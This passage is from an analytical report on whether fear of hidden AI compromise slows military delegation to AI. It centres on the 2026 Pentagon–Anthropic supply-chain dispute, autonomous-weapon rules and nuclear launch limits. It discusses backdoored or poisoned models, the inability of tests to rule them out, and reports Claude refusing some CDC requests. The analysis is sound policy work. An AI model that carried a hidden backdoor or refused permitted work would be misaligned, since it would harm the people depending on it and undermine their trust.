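| Nuclear weapons in Europe | Use without the president's permission | Congress and the president | Added locks | No |

The availability of a substitute is the explanation that best fits these outcomes. The US Army could buy other drones and American diplomats could stay in their old embassy, but Iran had no other way to enrich uranium on that scale. Crypto AG is a partial exception. Other companies also sold cipher machines, though customers had little reason to trust them more.

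An army considering AI for command decisions nearly always has a substitute, because its officers can keep making those decisions themselves. Fear of hidden compromise could therefore slow delegation more than it slowed the purchase of jets or centrifuges. But once an army has cut its planning staff and trained a generation of officers to work with a model, it may no longer be able to return to making those decisions without one.

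High stakes slowed adoption less than the decision rule described earlier implies. Under that rule, states should hold back most where a compromise would be catastrophic. Yet the United States put computers into its nuclear forces after Reagan's warning, and kept adding nuclear weapons in Europe after Congress had found them poorly guarded. A likely explanation is that the military gain from these weapons was also extremely large. The stakes had a clearer effect on safeguards. Nuclear weapons got coded locks and an isolated network, while the Predator flew for years without encryption.

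Proof of compromise didn't reliably stop adoption either. Iran kept enriching uranium after it had proof of Stuxnet, while the US Army banned DJI drones without publishing any proof. Proof may help a system stay in use, because the owner can see what to repair. Engineers could remove Stuxnet once they understood it, and the Pentagon could encrypt its video link once it knew that militants were watching. When there is only a vague suspicion, engineers have nothing specific to fix, and leaders have to decide how much they trust the supplier. Argentina's experience with Crypto AG suggests that a salesman's confident answer can be enough to reassure them. Proof might help less with a large AI model, because an owner who proved that it had a backdoor might still be unable to remove it with certainty.

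The US Army and Ukraine had the same fear about DJI but made different decisions, seemingly because waiting was more dangerous for Ukraine. It was fighting an invasion, whereas the US Army did not depend on the company's drones for its survival. Peacetime bans are therefore weak evidence of what a state would do in a war. A government that rejects an AI model while it has time to look for another might accept it, despite the same doubts, once it starts losing.

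These explanations are tentative, because twelve cases can't separate four causes that often occur together. We also can't use the cases to estimate how often states accept insecure systems. They are famous cases, and most became famous because someone was using a system when its weakness came to light. If a government quietly rejected a product it found suspicious, there would have been no scandal to make the case famous.

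The resulting bias could be large. Suppose 100 states have doubts about a system, and 60 adopt it anyway while 40 quietly reject it. If the public hears about one in five of the adoptions but only one in 20 of the rejections, it will know of 12 adoptions and two rejections. Judging from those cases, 86% of the states would appear to have ignored their doubts, when only 60% did.

A fair estimate would need a list of systems chosen without knowing what happened to them. The weapons that Pentagon testers examined between 2012 and 2017 would be a good start, since researchers could check whether the programmes with the worst test results bought fewer weapons or fielded them later. But GAO withheld the weapons' names, which are classified, so only people with access to the secret test reports could do the study.

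## What did the Pentagon do when it said it feared sabotage of its AI?

In March 2026 the Pentagon said that Anthropic might sabotage Claude, an AI model the Pentagon was using in the war against Iran. It ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, turned to other suppliers and kept using AI. The episode resembles the US Army's ban on DJI drones, when the Army distrusted a supplier but kept using drones. But a federal judge found that the stated fear was a pretext for punishing a critic. If she was right, the episode is weak evidence of what a state does when it really fears hidden compromise.

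### From the first contracts to the ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

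By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon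 move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy in an AI strategy that ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The strategy's passage on responsible AI was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The Pentagon did not record any supply-chain risk from Anthropic until 2 March, more than seven weeks later, so fear of sabotage doesn't explain why it wanted fewer restrictions.

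A misunderstanding may have made the negotiations harder. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

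Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Anthropic's head of policy, who attended the meeting, later testified that Hegseth did not call the models insecure or open to compromise. The government did not dispute her account.

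### The order to remove Claude

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the armed forces. The war against Iran began the next day.

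Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, using two procurement laws. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks within 180 days, by the start of September.

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the one before her, along with the wider bans. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other. The appeals judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude while the cases continued.

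### What Michael feared and how Anthropic answered

Judge Lin found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. Michael warned that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the Pentagon would have to "operate a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that the black box might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

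Michael also explained why he thought the risk had grown. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an "approval role" in operations, become increasingly hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude in an operation. He later said the "approval role" referred to a December meeting where Anthropic had said the Pentagon would need to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits.

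The memo combined an open dispute over the two contractual limits with a fear of secret tampering. A backdoor or a secret change to Claude during a war would be a hidden compromise, but the contractual limits were not, because the Pentagon knew about them.

Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with Claude once the Pentagon had it. After delivering a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model or see what users type. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software and has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. Even the ban on lethal autonomous warfare existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it.

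The government offered no evidence against this account, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic would quite likely alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name for itself). The government now feared that Anthropic would poison a future model before delivering it.

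Anthropic's answer deals well with the fear of remote interference but not of a backdoor. A company that planted a backdoor during training would not need access afterwards, and a model that never changes would keep the backdoor. The Pentagon's tests could easily miss it too, so Michael was right that a supplier could hide something in a model.

But the same is true of every supplier. The government conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining reason to exclude Anthropic while keeping other suppliers was that it distrusted the company.

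### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The designation she reviewed relied on a 2011 law covering the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read the law as aimed at covert acts and hacking, and found no "articulable basis" for suspecting that Anthropic would do such things. The Pentagon had been checking its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes, but its lawyers did not claim to have found any.

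The Pentagon's process also counted against it. Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, finished the memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. The law also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but Judge Lin found no evidence that he had considered any.

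Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth's announcement had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its conduct in the press as one reason he distrusted it. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

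### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That designation relied on a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed such a risk.

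Katsas relied mainly on what Anthropic did openly. The company trains restrictions into Claude, and more than once these had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Government lawyers had repeatedly cited a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or disliked how Anthropic fixed the problem.

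According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but judged the company by what it did to Claude. In response to the point that Anthropic can't reach a deployed model, the majority said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour again each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber".

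This reasoning is stronger than the claim about remote interference. The Pentagon could protect itself from bad updates by keeping one approved version indefinitely, but that version would soon fall behind the models its rivals were using. If it accepts new versions, it must also accept the maker's latest choices, and testing may not reveal them all. But the same problem applies to any company that trains a model for the Pentagon.

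The judges' remarks at the May hearing showed the same difficulty. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as worrying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Every advanced language model is unpredictable and hard to inspect, so the Pentagon would have to exclude them all if those traits made a model too risky.

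Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", "manipulate" should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress had not meant the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

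| | Designation under the 2011 law | Designation under the 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What the law covers | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction and other manipulation |
| Who ruled | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Did Anthropic pose a covered risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
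| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Judge Lin set it aside | It remains in force |

Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower 2011 law, so both courts can be right about whether Anthropic posed a covered risk. They disagree about the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and acted only after negotiations broke down. Judge Lin gave more weight to the weeks before the designation, which Hegseth first threatened after the dispute had reached the press and announced the day after Amodei publicly refused. Henderson didn't address motive because she had already concluded that the 2018 law did not allow the exclusion.

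On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic argued the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The full court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

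### What the Pentagon changed

The Pentagon found a replacement quickly. Judge Lin cites a news article reporting that OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor. Hegseth had promised to move to "a better and more patriotic service" and had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers.

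It is less clear how far the Pentagon went in removing Claude. Clearinghouse reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. But government lawyers told Judge Lin that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. She attributed this to her temporary order.

There is no sign that the dispute made the Pentagon use less AI. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military also said people made the final decisions. The Pentagon never suggested returning Maven's work on targets to human analysts. Under the conditions set out at the start, this counts against the hypothesis, since the Pentagon changed supplier and kept using AI.

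A new supplier would reduce the danger that Anthropic itself had planted something in the model, but it would not remove the danger from poisoned web pages, insiders or foreign spies. A company's agreement to "any lawful use" doesn't show that its model hasn't been compromised, and those terms could increase the damage from a compromise.

Suppose the Pentagon had put the chance that Claude was compromised at 2.85%, with 2% for sabotage by Anthropic and 0.85% for everything else. Switching to a supplier it fully trusted not to sabotage the model would cut the chance to 0.85%. But the expected loss would still rise if the new contract allowed uses in which a compromise would do more than about 3.4 times as much damage. A government worried mainly about hidden compromise would therefore have reason to be careful about adding such uses. The Pentagon instead insisted on being free to add any lawful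 use.

Once a contractual ban is removed, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies prevent it from using a model for lethal autonomous warfare, though it may never do so. Anthropic argued for slower delegation, mainly because Claude might make mistakes, while the officials who warned of sabotage wanted fewer limits.

### Was the fear a pretext?

Lawyers suspected from the start that the Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage was a pretext. On 2 March, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called the designation "political theater" in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

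Several of the government's actions are hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude. On 4 March, two days after describing the company as an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. According to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in April.

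The government also left open an obvious route for sabotage. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers told Judge Lin the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude to write software for military national security systems. If Anthropic had poisoned Claude, the model could plant flaws in that software. An official who really feared poisoning would probably have dealt with this use early, though the Pentagon could still have banned it separately, and the lawyers may have been trying to make the designation look modest.

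Some of the other evidence is weaker. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using a model that it said might fail in battle, but it might have done the same even if its fear was real, because replacing software in the middle of a war is slow and risky. The Mythos work shows that parts of the government trusted Anthropic, but it doesn't show that Michael did.

The email about a deal is more damaging, because it conflicts with what the government argued later. If a signed contract would have satisfied the Pentagon, its main concern was probably the two open limits. If it feared, as its lawyers claimed by the summer, that Anthropic would secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, a signed contract would have given it little protection.

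Anthropic's open refusal to sign is weak evidence that it would cheat in secret, though officials could reasonably argue that a company's willingness to sign is evidence of its intentions. A supplier planning to sabotage the Pentagon would do better to accept the terms, keep its access and avoid attention, whereas Anthropic argued in public and offered to help the Pentagon replace it.

There is a better case that the Pentagon's real worry was losing control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer filed a brief for the government, but accepting this point doesn't require taking its side. A commander could reasonably refuse to rely on a model whose limits might keep it from doing a task during a battle, even if its maker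 had been honest about them.

Michael's memo supports this reading. He wrote that Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk because its restrictive terms gave it "an operational veto". Most likely, the Pentagon objected to the limits and resented the public criticism, and the language of sabotage gave it a legal way to act on both. Michael may also have believed some of what he wrote about backdoors.

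If so, the episode is only weak evidence about hidden compromise. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that real fear slows delegation. If it does, the probability that a frightened Pentagon would have kept using AI as before is 40%, and if it doesn't, 80%. If the fear was a pretext, the probability is 90% either way.

| Chance that the Pentagon's fear was real | Belief that real fear slows delegation, after seeing the Pentagon carry on |
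|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 30% | 46% |
| 0% | 50% |

If there is a 30% chance that the fear was real, this case barely moves the belief from 50%. Better evidence would come from a case in which a military found something suspicious in a model it liked, from a supplier it had no quarrel with, and had to decide what to do next.

The dispute may still affect delegation, whatever the Pentagon's motive. An official can always raise the possibility of a backdoor, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it easier to exclude a company that openly limits its product. The technology trade group CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling has left contractors more uncertain. Anthropic had told Judge Lin that the full set of bans could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. Other suppliers that saw those figures might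 drop their own limits on autonomous weapons to avoid the same treatment, in which case the Pentagon's accusation of sabotage would have sped up delegation.

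## Where do armed forces still hold back, and is compromise the reason?

Armed forces still hold back from letting AI decide on a nuclear launch and, less firmly, from letting offensive weapons choose their own targets. Officials mostly cite law, accountability and reliability as the reasons for these limits. Many of their rules also reflect a fear of tampering, but that fear has mostly led governments to ban certain suppliers, toughen contracts and order more tests. It is hard to find a public case of a state keeping a decision in human hands mainly because it feared hidden compromise, though secrecy may conceal some.

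| Decision | Practice in late 2026 | Main reasons for the limits | Weight of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting intelligence and proposing targets | Wide use in war, with a person formally deciding | Accuracy, accountability | Low, and mainly about which supplier to use |
| Choosing and attacking targets | Automatic defences for decades, but apparently little offensive use | Law, accountability, unreliability, loss of control | Low to moderate |
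| Nuclear warning and planning | Growing interest in AI support | Errors, false confidence, manipulation | Moderate |
| Nuclear launch | Public promises of human control | Moral and political responsibility, catastrophic error | Low, because the limit would exist anyway |

The weights are judgements, and the evidence behind them is best for the United States, which publishes more than its rivals do.

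### Decision support has few limits

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that about 50,000 people used the Maven Smart System in January 2026 and more than 100,000 did by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

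Maven's user base doubled while the Pentagon was calling the maker of Claude, one of the models Maven uses, a sabotage risk. If the accusation had made commanders wary of AI in general, Maven's growth would probably have slowed, but Mazol said "Everybody wants this." The number of users doesn't show how much they delegate, since some may only look at maps.

Other forces use similar tools. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) lists Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela among the places where AI has supported real operations. It also predicts that armed forces will adopt AI agents over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to offensive hacking.

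Security does slow the training of models. Mazol called computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because it can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. That rule presumably exists mainly to stop secrets from leaking, rather than to stop tampering with the model. In response, the Pentagon has asked Congress to pay for government-owned data centres, which would let it train more models.

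The Pentagon is using AI models before its standard checks on them are ready. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the defense act that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. The Pentagon had already used Maven in the Iran war nearly two years before the second deadline, though it may well test Maven in other ways.

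The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 Pentagon users a year, which could leave out a model that only a small planning staff uses. Basumallik and colleagues point out that such models may be among the most powerful and consequential. An enemy might also prefer to compromise such a model, since a few dozen planners can matter more than thousands of ordinary users.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

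The main American limit on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a 2012 Pentagon policy revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that someone could study an area, decide to send a weapon there and let it operate by itself.

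Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, illustrates how unclear the boundary is. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is uncertain whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks, because the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists. Tan worries about who would answer for an unlawful strike, a problem that would remain even if the drones' software were perfectly secure.

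Tan thinks the natural reading of Pentagon policy is that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. No reports contradict this, but the Pentagon has not directly confirmed it. The Pentagon is also developing weapons that could fall into this category, including armed jet skis under Project Whiplash.

The directive is less of a barrier than it looks. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or every weapon that did need it had received a waiver.

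Some of the restraint may have come from a misunderstanding. A former official whose office worked on the 2023 revision wrote in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon had believed the old directive banned autonomous weapons. An engineer who abandoned a design because of that belief would have looked cautious to outsiders, even though the decision had nothing to do with the weapon's security.

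The original text of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required testing to minimise failures that could cause unintended attacks or let unauthorised parties take control. It listed enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the possible causes of failure, alongside human error, faulty code and jamming. The Pentagon therefore officially recognised the danger of hidden compromise well before it bought large language models. But it prescribed much the same remedies for all these causes, namely robust design and realistic tests, and a weapon that passed could go ahead.

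Tampering is also a fairly small part of the critics' case. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised directive an inadequate response to ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns. Of these, only security concerns clearly include tampering, and they would also include other dangers.

American policy is now moving towards faster use. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, which fell in early September. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the services' scattered drone programmes. Its planners want initial operating capability by October 2027, according to an internal memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to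 firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing authority if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation.

Vincent attributes the slow adoption of cheap drones so far to technical and structural problems. A command with one budget and one chain of authority could fix some of these problems, but would do little to settle doubts about whether an enemy had poisoned a drone's targeting model.

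A U.S. Senate committee wants more safeguards on autonomous weapons without giving them up. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the committee's draft of the next defense act, which would require people to supervise the weapons and be able to stop them. The weapons would also have to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that the weapons worked against "adaptive adversaries", which could include adversaries who tampered with the weapons. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

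Those tests look less likely under the Pentagon's budget request, which Liang reports would cut the testing office's budget by two-thirds. The office had already missed most of its planned F-35 cybersecurity tests, partly for lack of staff. A government that considered tampering a reason to wait would probably spend more on looking for it.

The House version of the bill is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. But it would go further in one respect by requiring guidelines for AI that supports planning, target development and the choice of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Those guidelines would cover systems like Maven, which aren't weapons but can influence a strike.

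### How Washington answers the fear of tampering

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke about autonomous weapons at Vanderbilt University on 23 April 2026. His quoted remarks in The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* were about using AI more and improving how the military buys it. The article presented the talk as a sign that military leaders were struggling to protect AI from manipulation and data poisoning, but those were the reporter's words.

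Caine said autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do", and that the armed forces had to make language models a normal part of their work and "become early adopters". According to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026), he wanted better contracts that would share risk between buyers and sellers. He may have deeper worries that he didn't voice in public, but none of his quoted remarks suggests that the Pentagon should delegate less until it can rule out tampering.

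Trump's June memorandum deals with tampering more directly. It orders security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the agencies depend on, or secretly make material changes to it. It also orders integrity tests and gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI.

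A contract may deter a supplier that worries about losing business, but it won't deter a foreign intelligence service that isn't a party to it, and it can't reveal a backdoor already in the model. Agencies must therefore rely mainly on tests, and no test can yet show that a large model is free of backdoors. The memorandum nonetheless orders agencies to bring in the most advanced models "without delay".

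Congress has been somewhat more cautious. Its 2025 defense act tells the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI that cover insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and to apply them to contractors. But the Pentagon must weigh the benefits of these standards against how much they would slow AI down. Hegseth argued in his January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means that a model does what its makers intend, so he was not writing specifically about sabotage. But an official who applied the same reasoning to a possible backdoor would still field the system.

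The act also bans some foreign AI products, including DeepSeek's. Fear of a disloyal supplier probably was the reason for this ban, but the ban restricts only whose AI the Pentagon can use. An analyst who can't use DeepSeek can do the same work with an American model.

### Nuclear launch is the firmest limit

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, calls the agreement encouraging but notes that it isn't binding. He wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems. If he is right, the two leaders gave up little by agreeing not to hand the launch decision to AI.

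They also said nothing as demanding as a 2022 promise by France, Britain and the United States. In a paper for the United Nations, those governments said they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. "Informing" would cover the warning that reaches a president. The paper did not mention AI, and American diplomats later removed similar nuclear language from their draft declaration on military AI before publishing it.

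Commanders want AI's help with the work that comes before a launch decision. General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping AI subordinate to human authority. That would leave the final choice to a human, but a compromised planning tool could still narrow the options that person sees.

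American rules on AI and nuclear weapons are less settled than the politicians' statements suggest. The defense act Congress passed in December 2024 says that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm an order is genuine. Of all the nuclear limits, this one comes closest to naming hidden compromise as a concern, but it states a policy and doesn't ban a particular use.

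The Biden administration had also told agencies, in a framework that accompanied a 2024 national security memorandum, not to remove people from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's June memorandum cancelled the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include that framework. A classified annex or other Pentagon rules may keep the same limit. According to Good Morning America (2026), Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, and said, "I wouldn't allow AI to do it."

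The Senate committee's bill would turn the nuclear limit into law by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, which the committee's bill would not do. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the committee's rules.

Besides manipulation by an enemy, Shanahan worries that errors could spread between connected systems, that leaders under pressure could trust machines too much, and that many models working together could behave in unplanned ways. He quotes a warning by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, that complex new technologies "will produce accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage". Even if engineers could rule out all three, Shanahan would leave the launch decision to people, because he thinks machines cannot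 replicate moral judgement. Better audits might therefore change his view of AI in warning systems, but not of AI in launch decisions.

### China worries in print and keeps buying

Chinese military writers openly discuss the risk of tampering. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war. The writers complained of poor data, weak networks and inadequate testing. They also feared that enemies could attack AI systems through cyberspace, and doubted whether commanders could trust advice that nobody could explain.

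These articles show that the concern exists, but they are a poor guide to what the Chinese military will do. Some authors work at institutions that would receive money to solve the problems they describe, so they have a reason to stress those problems. Journal articles also take time to appear, and most of those Bresnick reviewed predate the spread of large language models.

China's purchases suggest that the concern has not stopped adoption. In 2025 CSET researchers found more than 2,800 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 Reuters reported that DeepSeek had appeared in about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year. *Off Target*, the 2026 CNAS paper on language models in China's command systems, supports the same conclusion. A contract notice doesn't show how much a machine will decide, and some of these systems may only translate documents or sort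 files. But there should be fewer notices if writers' fears of poisoned data had persuaded the leadership to wait.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including members of the military's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama, an American model, into a tool called ChatBIT for answering military questions. ChatBIT was a research project, and there was no sign that the army had put it into service. The researchers may have thought an enemy's model safe enough for an experiment, or they may have had nothing better. The later tenders for DeepSeek are consistent with distrust of foreign suppliers, since buying from a domestic supplier is a common response to it.

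In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China also called for military AI to remain under human control. Fear of hacking may be part of the reason, but the Communist Party's insistence on absolute control of the armed forces is a strong reason in itself. The Party would probably dislike any commander, human or machine, whose loyalty it couldn't check, so China's leaders would probably be more alarmed than any other government by a secret loyalty in a model. Because the Party has both reasons to keep humans in control, it is very hard to tell from outside whether it fears foreign tampering or just losing control.

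### Russia and Israel depend on foreign technology

Russia distrusts foreign AI at least as openly. In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin said it would be unacceptable for foreign models to dominate in Russia, because Western systems ignored Russian culture and reflected other people's values. His answer was to develop more Russian AI. At the United Nations, Russian diplomats accept that people should control weapons, but they argue that each state should decide what form that control takes, and they oppose a binding treaty.

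The war in Ukraine has tested how much this distrust matters. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone called the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets by itself. It reported that the drone's computer was Chinese and contained a processor from Nvidia, an American company. Ukraine has an interest in publicising such findings because it wants tighter export controls. If the report was right, Russia trusted target selection to hardware from a country that was helping to arm Ukraine. Russia had few good substitutes, and it may also have judged the risk to be small, because a hidden fault would be much harder to plant in a processor than in a model, especially if the parts were bought through intermediaries.

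Israel is a smaller power with a friendlier supplier. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to nearly 200 times its earlier level within months of the October 2023 attack. The military used it to search and translate material from mass surveillance, which it then compared with its own targeting systems. Israel builds advanced software of its own, but it evidently needed more in wartime than it could supply itself.

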